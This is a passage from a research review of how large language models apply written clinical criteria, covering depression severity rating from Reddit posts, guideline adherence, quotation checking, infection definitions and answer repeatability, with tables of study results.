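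Guideline revisions provide natural tests of this kind. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), clinicians assessed 300 model responses about revised recommendations. They judged separately whether each response reflected the direction of the change, was consistent with the new guidance, and included every relevant detail, such as doses and thresholds. A response might correctly explain that treatment now starts earlier but give the wrong starting threshold. If the prompt contained the new recommendation, such an error is evidence that the model did not apply it. Otherwise, the model may simply have learned the old edition.

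### Changing the record

If the man with the broken ankle loses his appetite, he has five symptoms and the correct answer becomes yes. But a model that ignored the rule might also change its answer, because poor appetite makes anyone sound more depressed. A better test would use a case where the rule and the general impression lead to different answers. In the five-symptom version, the researcher could change every mention of "three weeks" to "ten days". The man would sound just as unwell but no longer meet the two-week requirement, so the answer should go back to no.

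In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to medical exam questions, without supplying a guideline. They changed patients' ages or sex, turned "mild" into "severe", and replaced "reports fever" with "does not report fever". They then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its chain-of-thought mentioned the new detail. In 72.9% of cases, neither happened. For example, when they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

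The 72.9% is not an error rate, because the models may often have been right not to change their answers. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The models may also have noticed a detail and dismissed it without writing about it.

Two further experiments give stronger reasons to doubt the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues deleted, replaced or reordered steps in it and had the models continue from the damaged version, and the median change in accuracy was about zero. Asking for reasoning also gave no general advantage over asking for the answer alone. They call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't determine the answer, though it could still help a reader check it. The models whose reasoning they could examine were mostly small, so newer models may behave differently. Still, a chain-of-thought that cites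 every criterion isn't enough to show that the criteria produced the answer.

#### How much each finding counts

A model's support for an answer can change a great deal without changing the answer. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) measured that support in five small models. In their main dataset, they divided each case into eight findings and showed the models every combination of them. For each combination, they calculated the difference between the model's support for a diagnosis and for its nearest competitor, which they call the margin.

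They also looked for findings that had an extra effect together. For two findings, the calculation is:

interaction = margin with both − margin with the first only − margin with the second only + margin with neither

Suppose a model's margin for pneumonia is 0 with neither fever nor cough, 1 with either alone, and 4 with both. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, so fever and cough together add two points beyond their separate effects. That would be sensible, since doctors also give some findings more weight when they occur together.

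Five medical reviewers assessed 130 of the strongest interactions and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions involved absent findings. In some, not having travelled recently increased support for an asthma attack or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The sample deliberately included 20 interactions that the software had flagged for misuse of absent findings, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how often such errors occur. GPT-4o had similar trouble with phrases such as "denies neurological deficits" when it worked through a headache guideline.

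Liao and colleagues then removed suspicious findings to test whether they affected the diagnosis. In cases of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, they deleted a family history that named the disease. BioMistral-7B changed its diagnosis, while Qwen2.5-7B kept its diagnosis by a much smaller margin. Checking only the final answer would have missed the effect on Qwen. The study did not give the models guidelines, but researchers could use the same method to measure how much a written criterion contributes to a model's answer.

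#### Training on changed cases

When a guideline is written as code, a program can find edits to a patient's case that must change the answer. *MedGuideX* turned recommendations into short programs, ran each one on an invented patient, changed one fact, and ran it again. It kept only the 7,205 of 7,993 pairs in which the result changed.

They used these pairs to train a model rather than to test one. The questions hid some of the patient's facts, so the model had to infer values for them that fitted the original recommendation, apply the change, and predict the new recommendation. Training began with a mix of these and ordinary questions and ended with ordinary questions only.

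The researchers compared the trained model with other ways of using guidelines, all based on Qwen3.5-9B. Across four sets of exam questions and diagnostic cases, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 53.3% accuracy without help and 54.1% with retrieved guideline passages. Training on the guideline logic raised accuracy to 58.8%, while training on the raw guideline text lowered it to 48.5%. A prompt that built a decision tree from retrieved recommendations did worst, at 40.2%. This result is compatible with the large gains from decision trees in *MedGUIDE*, because each question there came with the right tree. Here, the system had to find suitable recommendations for general medical questions, many of which may have had none.

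The training evidently improved the model's medical answers, but none of the four benchmarks tested whether it would follow a rule in the prompt. Because training stores the guideline's logic in the model itself, the model might keep applying the old guideline after it changes, as the political models kept to their original labels.

### Scoring the steps

*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* compares each model's steps with the path that the guideline prescribes, as well as checking its conclusion. A second model scores how well each pair of steps matches, from 0 to 1, and the cost of a pair is 1 minus that score. An alignment program then pairs the two sequences in order at the lowest total cost. The final measure is the average cost over the K pairs:

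path cost = (cost₁ + cost₂ + … + cost_K) / K

Suppose the guideline requires checking the patient's age, checking kidney function and choosing a dose. A model does the first and last correctly but skips the kidney check. The program still has to pair that check with something, and the best match scores only 0.25. The mismatches for the three steps are 0, 0.75 and 0, so the path cost is 0.75 / 3 = 25%, and lower is better. When two people chose which of two paths was closer to the guideline, this measure matched their choices 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

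The table adds path costs to the MEGA-CDP accuracies given earlier, and includes Qwen3-235B. Here the model received a complete description of the patient.

| Model | Path cost | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 60.9% |

GPT-5.4 followed the guideline's path most closely but reached fewer correct conclusions than Qwen3-235B, which followed it noticeably less well. A model can ask all the right questions in the right order and make a mistake at the last one, or skip steps and still reach the right conclusion, perhaps by association. Because every model received the guideline, the results can't show how many correct conclusions the models would have reached without it.

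In this version of the test, the path is only what the model writes, so like the reasoning that Xu and colleagues examined, it may not show how the model reached its answer. A second version avoids much of that problem by having the model question a simulated patient and treating its questions as the path. If the model never asks about kidney function and the patient never mentions it, the model can't have used that information.

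In this version, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 40.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, reached the right conclusion in only 45.4% of cases. In one case it got right, it still left out some steps, added unnecessary ones and took others in the wrong order.

### Checking the quotations

Asking for quotations is the easiest of the three tests to use, because it needs only one version of the prompt, but it can mislead. Suppose the model marks guilt as present for the man with the broken ankle and quotes him: "I feel guilty that my wife has to do everything while I'm ill." A program can confirm that he wrote exactly those words, but the criterion excludes guilt about being ill, so the judgement is wrong even though the quotation is accurate. Someone still has to decide whether the quoted words satisfy the criterion.

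In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 invented questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received relevant sections of four guidelines and had to give an exact quotation for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 5 gave one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 98.3% and 75.6%. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. A model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and its verdicts agreed well with those of two people (kappa 0.86 and 0.81).

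Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation didn't cover. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. Other claims turned a weak recommendation into a strong one, or extended advice for one group of patients to everybody.

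The figure for Claude Opus 5 is low mainly because the model usually quoted too little of the necessary text it had read, not because it invented most of its claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for the missing support, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Explicitly requiring the quotations to support every part of a claim helped most models but didn't close the gap.

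Software can prevent false quotations. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of hospital and national guidelines and had models answer questions by choosing line numbers. A program then fetched those lines, so the wording was always exact. This worked better than asking the models to copy the text, and it recovered up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. A model can still choose the wrong line or leave out an important one.

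Both studies took their quotations from guidelines, but a judgement about a patient needs support from both the patient's record and the criteria. For each symptom it marks present, the model could give a line number from each, including any exclusion in the criteria. A reviewer would then see the man's sentence about his wife beside the rule that guilt about being ill does not count.

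## Do criteria reduce errors or change which errors occur?

Accurate quotations don't guarantee an accurate judgement. In Chen's study of depression severity, two large models had to quote the post for every symptom they marked present, and at least 97.7% of their quotations matched it word for word. But a rule that converted one model's symptom counts into severity labels rated 49 of the 50 severe posts in one dataset too low. The same model missed only nine when asked directly. Its overall agreement with the reference standard was still nearly twice as high with the rule, so overall agreement can improve even when one serious kind of error becomes much more common.

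### Four ways to rate a post

Chen used two collections of Reddit posts that other researchers had labelled for severity. DepSeverity has four labels (minimum, mild, moderate and severe), and DepSign has three (not depressed, moderate and severe). Each test set contained 706 posts, with 56 labelled severe in DepSeverity and 50 in DepSign. Chen tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude-Sonnet-5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, all with hidden reasoning switched off.

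| Method | What the model does | What sets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Replies with a severity label and nothing else | The model |
| Chain-of-thought | Reasons freely about the symptoms, then gives a label | The model |
| Reasoning over the criteria | Marks each of nine symptoms, reasons, then gives a label | The model |
| Criteria extraction | Marks each of nine symptoms without seeing the severity labels | A counting rule |

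The nine symptoms come from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that covers the same symptoms as DSM-5. Chen set the thresholds for the counting rule in two ways.

The fixed thresholds used no labelled posts. Five or more symptoms, the DSM-5 threshold, meant severe, and no symptoms meant the lowest label. DSM-5 doesn't cover the symptom counts in between. For DepSeverity, Chen split them evenly, counting one or two symptoms as mild and three or four as moderate. For DepSign, one to four symptoms meant moderate.

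Chen fitted the thresholds by trying every possible setting on 600 labelled posts from outside the test set and keeping the one with the highest weighted kappa. The table shows the results for DeepSeek.

| Method | DepSeverity: weighted kappa | DepSeverity: severe posts missed | DepSign: weighted kappa | DepSign: severe posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.219 | 16 of 56 | 0.109 | 9 of 50 |
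| Chain-of-thought | 0.504 | 42 of 56 | 0.228 | 16 of 50 |
| Extraction, fixed thresholds | 0.423 | 55 of 56 | 0.207 | 42 of 50 |
| Extraction, fitted thresholds | 0.526 | 49 of 56 | 0.203 | 49 of 50 |

### What the 600 labels contributed

On DepSeverity, extraction with fitted thresholds has the highest kappa, 0.526, but it isn't fair to compare this with the 0.504 for chain-of-thought, which used none of the 600 correct labels used to fit the thresholds. Extraction without fitting has a kappa of 0.423. Both versions use the same extracted symptoms, so the whole difference between them comes from using the labels to fit the thresholds. Fitting lowered the threshold for severe from five symptoms to three.

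Chen then gave the other prompts the same help, using the 600 posts to find the best way to relabel each prompt's answers, for example by changing every "severe" to "moderate". This raised the direct question's kappa from 0.219 to 0.330. No relabelling improved chain-of-thought's kappa of 0.504. Fitted extraction still led chain-of-thought by 0.022, but that difference could easily be chance.

Extraction with fixed thresholds clearly beat the direct question on both datasets but did not beat chain-of-thought on either. It trailed chain-of-thought by 0.081 on DepSeverity, a gap that might disappear in another run. The three methods ranked in the same order with Claude-Sonnet-5, with kappas on DepSeverity of 0.299 for the direct question, 0.395 for extraction with fixed thresholds and 0.462 for chain-of-thought.

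For both large models, reasoning over the criteria agreed with the labels about as well as free reasoning did. This supports the argument for asking directly, because the models evidently didn't need a list of depression symptoms. They did need to reason, since each of the three models rated between 47% and 77% of posts too high when given the direct question. But Chen's prompt described each symptom in a single line, without exclusions or a minimum duration, so the experiment doesn't test the parts of a guideline that a model is least likely to know.

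Reasoning doesn't always improve a model's ratings. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, had models sort 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels of risk, using a prompt that defined the levels in clinical terms. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.696 when it answered immediately and 0.468 when it reasoned first. But on 405 single sentences written by a clinician, reasoning raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5%. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with short, clear statements but leads the model away from the definitions on long, untidy posts.

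That wouldn't explain why reasoning helped with Chen's Reddit posts. A possible explanation is that Chen's direct question gave only the names of the labels, so the models had to guess where each level began, and reasoning corrected some of their overrating. Krishnan and colleagues' prompt already contained definitions, so reasoning may have had less to correct.

### Why counting loses severe posts

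Chen tested the direct question, chain-of-thought and fitted extraction, in that order, with three models on two datasets. The share of severe posts missed rose from one method to the next in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

Extraction loses severe posts at the counting step. When a model reasoned over the criteria, its reply contained both its marks for the nine symptoms and its own severity label, so Chen could also work out severity by counting the marks and applying the fixed thresholds. On DepSign, the three models' own labels missed between 13 and 19 of the 50 severe posts, while the counts missed between 37 and 44. On DepSeverity, the labels missed 40 to 44 of the 56 severe posts, and the counts missed 55 to 56. The models had considered the same criteria in both cases, so the extra misses came from the counting.

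An invented post shows how this can happen:

> I can't see anything ever getting better. I don't want to wake up tomorrow.

A model would probably mark two symptoms present in the second post, hopelessness (which the PHQ-9 groups with depressed mood) and thoughts of being better off dead. The post doesn't mention sleep, appetite, energy or any other PHQ-9 symptom. The fixed rule for DepSeverity rates a post with two symptoms as mild. The man with the broken ankle has at least four, so the same rule would rate his post moderate or higher. Most clinicians would worry far more about the writer who has thoughts of being better off dead.

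The rule gives every symptom the same weight, so a wish not to wake up counts the same as a bad night's sleep. It also ignores how strong each symptom is. The PHQ-9 scores each symptom from 0 to 3 by how often it occurs, but Chen recorded only whether it was present. Chen notes that graded scores might narrow the gap with chain-of-thought.

Krishnan and colleagues tested a rule that combined eight risk factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with the self-harm scores from OpenAI's content moderation software. Its average F1 across the four risk levels was 0.393, compared with 0.562 for the best single model. But it separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones almost as well as that model did, with an F1 of 0.834 against 0.836. The rule was worse at finer distinctions but still identified most of the people at high risk. The moderation scores probably helped it identify them, because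 that software tends to rate posts too high.

#### Silence in the post

The larger problem is that a post isn't a questionnaire. Suppose someone has seven of the nine symptoms and mentions each one in a given post with a probability of one in three, independently of the others. The post will mention 2.3 symptoms on average. The chance that it mentions at least five is

(84 + 14 + 1) / 2,187 ≈ 0.045

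where the three terms in brackets are for exactly five, six and seven mentions. A rule that requires five symptoms would miss this person more than 95% of the time, even if the model read every post perfectly. If the probability of mentioning each symptom were one half, the rule would still miss the person 77% of the time.

At the extraction stage, Chen's prompt correctly handled symptoms a post didn't mention by keeping "unclear" separate from "absent". On DepSeverity, DeepSeek marked an average of 0.45 symptoms per post as present and hardly ever used "absent", which leaves about 8.5 of the nine symptoms unclear. But the rule then counted only the symptoms marked present, so unclear and absent symptoms both added nothing to the total.

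The second writer could have anywhere from two to nine symptoms, a range that includes totals below and above the threshold of five. The same is true of almost every post in which the model found fewer than five symptoms. Calling such a post mild assumes that the writer doesn't have the symptoms they didn't mention.

People who assess patients sometimes have an explicit way to avoid this assumption. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychologists read the transcripts of 101 interviews and could withhold a diagnosis. In the study, a withheld diagnosis indicates that the evidence was insufficient or that the person didn't meet the criteria, but it "does not establish absence of a disorder". Chen's severity scale has no such option, so every post must receive a label.

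Chen tried two ways to find more symptoms. The first, a prompt that let DeepSeek infer symptoms from the writer's circumstances, found 60% more symptoms on DepSeverity, but agreement with the labels fell slightly. The second, a longer list of symptoms, was more useful for catching severe posts. With the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory and the threshold still at five, DeepSeek missed 30 of DepSign's 50 severe posts, down from 42. But it had missed only 16 with chain-of-thought prompting.

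#### A score that tolerates missed cases

On DepSign, fitting the thresholds raised DeepSeek's cutoff for "severe" from five symptoms to six. The number of severe posts it correctly identified fell from eight to one, while weighted kappa barely changed, from 0.207 to 0.203.

Kappa is so insensitive here because severe posts are rare and calling one moderate is only a one-step error. In this part of the calculation, each such error adds 1 penalty point, so calling all 50 severe posts moderate adds 50. Calling a non-depressed post severe is a two-step error that adds 4 points, so 13 of these false alarms add 52, slightly more than missing every severe post.

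The extracted symptoms evidently contained more information about severe posts than the fitted count used, since a different rule can identify many of the posts it missed. Chen trained a statistical model on the same nine symptoms and gave extra weight to the rarer labels. On DepSeverity, this model missed 14 to 26 of the 56 severe posts, depending on which language model had extracted the symptoms, while the fitted count missed 43 to 49. The statistical model's kappas, from 0.421 to 0.454, were somewhat lower than the count's.

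A model that weighs the evidence itself can discount symptoms that a count would have included. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), five models read interview transcripts, wrote a short rationale and then answered yes or no for one psychiatric condition at a time. When they missed people with anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, the models had often noted evidence of symptoms in the rationale but discounted it because of protective circumstances in the person's life.

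### The exception: the smallest model

On DepSign, Qwen3.5-9B reached a weighted kappa of 0.255 using criteria extraction with fixed thresholds, compared with 0.162 using the direct question and 0.112 using chain-of-thought. Chen attributes the improvement to calibration, meaning how well a model's labels match the levels in the reference standard. A badly calibrated model may rank posts in a reasonable order but still label most of them severe.

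Qwen labelled most of the posts severe, and the counting rule largely stopped this. The table combines Chen's counts of posts labelled severe and severe posts missed.

| Method | Posts labelled severe | Actually severe | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 444 | 37 | 8.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 526 | 40 | 7.6% |
| Extraction, fixed thresholds | 38 | 3 | 7.9% |

Severe posts make up 7.1% of the test set, so picking posts at random would be right about as often. The rule removed hundreds of false alarms, but it removed correct alarms in almost the same proportion. For this model and label, the criteria changed how many posts the model called severe but did not make it better at choosing them.

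Relabelling supports the calibration explanation. When Chen used the 600 labelled posts to relabel Qwen's chain-of-thought answers, kappa rose from 0.112 to 0.219 and extraction's advantage was no longer significant. The new labels never included "severe", so they missed all 50 severe posts.

On DepSeverity, calibration explains less of the gap between extraction and chain-of-thought. Qwen found an average of only 0.26 symptoms per post. With fixed thresholds, extraction scored 0.322, slightly below chain-of-thought at 0.340. Extraction reached 0.489 with fitted thresholds, under which two symptoms were enough to rate a post severe. Adjusting chain-of-thought with the same labels raised its score only to 0.379. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real benefit from making a small model look for one symptom at a time, but Qwen was the only small model Chen tested, and the DepSeverity labels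 are doubtful.

### Records that leave less out

If most missed cases result from facts missing from the record, strict criteria should do less harm when the record is complete. Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, tested GPT-5.1 Thinking on 70 invented cases that contained every fact needed. The model had to decide whether each case met the official US definition of one of five hospital-acquired infections. Twenty-eight of the 70 did.

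The researchers uploaded the guideline definitions before every test, so the prompts differed only in procedure. The simplest prompt required a yes or no answer with a brief justification, and the strictest required an explicit check of each rule.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False alarms | Missed infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 78.6% | 96.4% | 14 of 42 | 1 of 28 |
| Explicit rule check | 95.7% | 100% | 3 of 42 | 0 of 28 |

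With the explicit check, specificity rose from 66.7% to 92.9%, and the model missed no additional infections. With the simpler prompt, the model often accepted clinically plausible infections that did not meet the definition. One patient with a catheter had symptoms and 80,000 bacterial colonies per millilitre of urine, which the model called an infection although the definition requires 100,000. Another patient developed pneumonia three days after coming off a ventilator, outside the permitted two days. The explicit check fixed both errors, but the model still misclassified a bloodstream infection that the definition assigns to a separate category because the patient had damaged mucous membranes and very few white blood cells.

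This is a real reduction in errors, but the conditions were ideal. Alzyood and colleagues expect lower accuracy on ordinary hospital notes, where facts are missing or scattered. Under the definitions, an infection counts only if every requirement is clearly met, so a missing temperature or date could lead to a "no" for a true infection.

More text about a person may also make a questionnaire more useful. *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?* (2025) used people's whole posting histories instead of single posts. Telling GPT-4o-mini to decide whether someone was depressed was among the worst methods, and having it work through the Beck inventory or the PHQ-9 did better. A third questionnaire did about as badly as the direct instruction, so the choice of questionnaire also mattered.

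The longer prompt that Schipper and colleagues used on Dutch emergency reports also improved both sensitivity and specificity, with specificity rising from 0.929 to 0.943. Much of the added text explained how doctors write. Helping a model understand a note can reduce both false positives and false negatives, whereas a stricter threshold usually reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

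#### When a model fills the gaps

Counting criteria can also overstate a patient's risk. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-Next to extract the items of two blood-clot risk scores from the records of 200 patients in 20 Chinese hospitals. Code then added up the points. The longer score, the Caprini, has nearly 40 items.

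A basic prompt that gave only the task and the output format reached an average F1 of 0.75 on the Caprini items. Adding medical definitions and worked examples raised this to 0.80. A prompt that specialists developed, with rules for judging each item and typical phrases from Chinese records, reached 0.93.

Even with the specialists' prompt, the total scores were less reliable than the items. The model correctly classified 96% of the patients at the highest level of risk but only 22% of those at low risk. Judging from the reported figures, there were only about nine low-risk patients, so the 22% figure is very uncertain. Small errors also have a large effect at this end of the scale, because one or two wrongly added points are enough to move a patient out of the low-risk group.

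Ma and colleagues attribute many of the errors to facts missing from the records. In one case, the model inferred from notes about a dressing and a raised limb that a patient had been confined to bed for more than three days. This model sometimes treated missing information as a "yes", whereas Chen's rule treated it as a "no", and neither system could refer the question to someone who knew the answer.

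### Screening and confirmation

Whether a stricter definition is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. For example, in *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for diarrhoea in the notes of patients taking a drug for Rett syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development. They kept the model and notes the same and changed only the definition of diarrhoea. Specialists had reviewed 183 periods of treatment or observation and found drug-related diarrhoea in 47.

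| What counts as diarrhoea | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any documented diarrhoea | 37 | 10 | 35 | 79% | 74% |
| Active diarrhoea that causes concern or a change in care | 30 | 17 | 12 | 64% | 91% |

The stricter definition raised accuracy from 75.2% to 84.2%. It avoided 23 false alarms but missed seven more cases, according to counts derived from the reported precision and recall. However, the differences between definitions weren't statistically significant, and Palacios and colleagues chose the best definition using the same 183 periods on which they tested it.

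Suppose missing a case is as bad as w false alarms. The broad definition's errors are then as bad as 10w + 35 false alarms, and the strict definition's are as bad as 17w + 12. These totals are equal when 7w = 23, or w ≈ 3.3. If a missed case is worse than about three false alarms, the broad definition is better despite its lower accuracy.

In screening, w is often large, because a person will check every alarm. Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to look for infections after surgery (*Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*). It found all of them, with a specificity of 69.4%, and reduced the number of cases staff had to screen by hand by 66%. Staff spent some time on false alarms, but the system saved them far more.

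A screen that misses few cases isn't necessarily a good one. If Qwen3.5-9B's direct answers were used to choose which DepSign posts a person should read, that person would read 444 of the 706 posts and still miss 13 of the 50 severe ones.

False alarms do more harm when the judgement leads straight to action. For suicide risk, Krishnan and colleagues list unwarranted involuntary assessments, unwanted calls to emergency contacts, and the loss of a place where the person felt safe to talk. Missing someone in danger can mean losing the short time in which help could save their life. A single instruction can shift a model's balance between false alarms and missed cases. When Krishnan and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level if in doubt, its F1 for separating higher from lower risk rose from 0.776 to 0.818.

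Confirming a diagnosis requires precision, and extra checking may improve it without new criteria. In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, both reasoning and a prompt to verify the answer raised precision, the share of the models' diagnoses that were correct, without significantly changing sensitivity.

A clinic could screen with a broad question and then confirm with strict criteria. But if the second step counts symptoms in the same short post, Chen's results on DepSign suggest that it will discard most of the severe cases the first step found. The second step needs new information, so someone would have to ask the writer who doesn't want to wake up tomorrow about the seven symptoms the post leaves out.

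## Are the answers more consistent?

Chen also sent the 706 DepSeverity posts a second time to the two large models, which run on outside companies' servers, to measure how often they change their answers to the same prompt. With chain-of-thought, one model changed 105 of its severity labels (about 15%) and the other changed 132 (about 19%). With criteria extraction, they changed 21 (about 3%) and 29 (about 4%).

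That is a large difference, but it covers only one of four kinds of consistency. An answer can also change with the prompt's wording of the criteria, the model used, and patient details that shouldn't matter. For the man with the broken ankle, the answer should stay "no" in all four cases below.

| Consistency between | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical runs | Nothing | A clinic submits his text twice |
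| Wordings | How the prompt expresses the same criteria | "Tiredness or low energy" becomes "fatigue or lack of energy" |
| Models | The model | The clinic switches to another company's model |
| Similar patients | Details that have no bearing on the criteria | His sister, not his brother, offers to bring the cards round |

### The same prompt twice

Chen's comparison used one repeat per model and one dataset. Chen didn't repeat the direct question, so the result doesn't show that criteria extraction is steadier than asking directly. An overall score can also miss many changes in individual labels. Weighted kappa changed by at most 0.022 between runs for either method, even when nearly one label in five changed.

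Counting symptoms may make the labels more consistent because a small change in the count can leave the label the same. The man with the broken ankle has four symptoms, and Chen's fixed rule for DepSeverity rates three or four as moderate. If a second run misses his poor concentration, the count falls to three and the label is still moderate. Chain-of-thought has no fixed rule for how much each symptom matters, so a slightly different reading could change the label. A narrow question, such as whether the post mentions poor sleep, also leaves less room for interpretation than a question about overall severity.

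This would help clear cases much more than borderline ones. Suppose each of the nine marks has a 2% chance of changing between runs, independently of the others, and a yes requires five symptoms. A person with seven symptoms in the first run would have to lose at least three for the answer to change, which happens less than once in a thousand runs. The man with four needs to gain only one, so his answer has about a 9% chance of changing.

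Chen didn't test this explanation. One test would be to repeat the prompt in which the model marks all nine symptoms and then chooses its own label. If the explanation is right, the model's label should change more often than the result of counting the marked symptoms. The dataset may also have made extraction look unusually consistent, because the models found no symptoms in most DepSeverity posts.

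*Performance of large language models in prescription review* offers some indirect support. It tested five models twice, and the two least repeatable were consistent on rule-based errors, such as the wrong route for a drug. Their answers varied most on drug interactions and on whether a drug suited the diagnosis, but that may be because those questions are harder.

Written criteria don't guarantee repeatable answers. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (2026), Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues had four models score 122 case summaries by medical students five times each, with a scoring rubric in every prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost perfectly repeatable, at 0.99 or above. GPT-4o and Mistral Large reached at least 0.80, except with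 the plainest prompt. The small Mistral 7B ranged from 0.32 to 0.52.

Worked examples can also make answers more repeatable. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* (Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues, 2026), five chatbots sorted 3,831 real Portuguese referrals to an eye clinic into 16 categories. Each chatbot sorted them three times with only the list of categories, and three times with 957 labelled referrals added to the prompt. The table shows how often a referral got the same category in all three runs.

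| System | Categories only | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 72.0% | 93.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| Perplexity Pro | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 59.8% | 63.1% |

The gains ranged from about 3 to 22 percentage points, so a clinic can't assume that examples would help its own system much. The study added examples, not guideline text. The chatbots also received all the referrals in one long list, which could have caused variation that wouldn't occur if each referral had its own prompt.

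### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the word (or piece of a word) with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

Hosted models often don't give the same answer each time they get the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

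Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change how the results are rounded. If two words have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. The calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but a clinic can't choose which other requests share its batch.

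Many hosted models reject or ignore a temperature setting of zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models through two services each. Of the 14 combinations, eight rejected temperature zero and four accepted the setting but ignored it. Suzuki sent each combination the same 70 requests, five times a day for two days. Each request gave a written requirement for a medical device and asked whether the manufacturer's documents met it. All 14 combinations returned different text for at least one request, and 12 changed at least one verdict.

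One requirement called for at least two blood glucose meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The criterion was very precise, but the two definite answers relied on different experiments in the same document. Within one day, the model changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests and the passages it cited on 23, so it sometimes cited different passages for the same verdict.

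Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server with software that keeps each answer from being affected by the other requests processed with it. Across 700 outputs, repeats of the same request always gave identical results. When Suzuki turned this feature off and sent eight requests at a time, the text varied for 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict for five. The feature made the run 18% slower. A hospital that needs exactly repeatable answers may have to run its own model. The test used device documents, so the rates could differ for patient records.

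A low temperature can still help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering in consistency and reliability with the evidence-based guideline for LLMs*, asked 2023 models to grade the evidence behind 34 recommendations for osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints. They used four prompts, all with the same grading criteria, and asked each question five times. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.002 to 0.984 across nine versions of the models. Lowering the temperature from one to zero raised kappa in all 12 comparisons, but kappa at zero still ranged from 0.285 to 0.984, depending on the model and how the prompt told it to reason. The models are now obsolete, and the study is mainly useful as an early warning against judging repeatability from a single prompt.

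### The same criteria in other words

Even if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, two people who write down the same criteria will word them differently. Murin (2026) used discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, to test how much the wording matters (*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*). GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano extracted 17 facts from each summary, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury. For each fact, the models could answer yes, no or "not documented".

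Murin wrote three prompts with the same facts and the same permitted answers. One described the task in prose, another told the model to find supporting passages before answering, and the third was a questionnaire. The table shows the median kappa between prompts on 1,500 summaries, first with all three answers kept separate and then with "no" and "not documented" merged.

| Answers | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 |
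|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, not documented | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Yes, anything else | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Even with written criteria, a model's answers still depend on how the prompt is worded. In a larger set of 6,500 summaries, 69% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". The answers mostly agreed on what was present but not on whether something was recorded as absent or just not mentioned.

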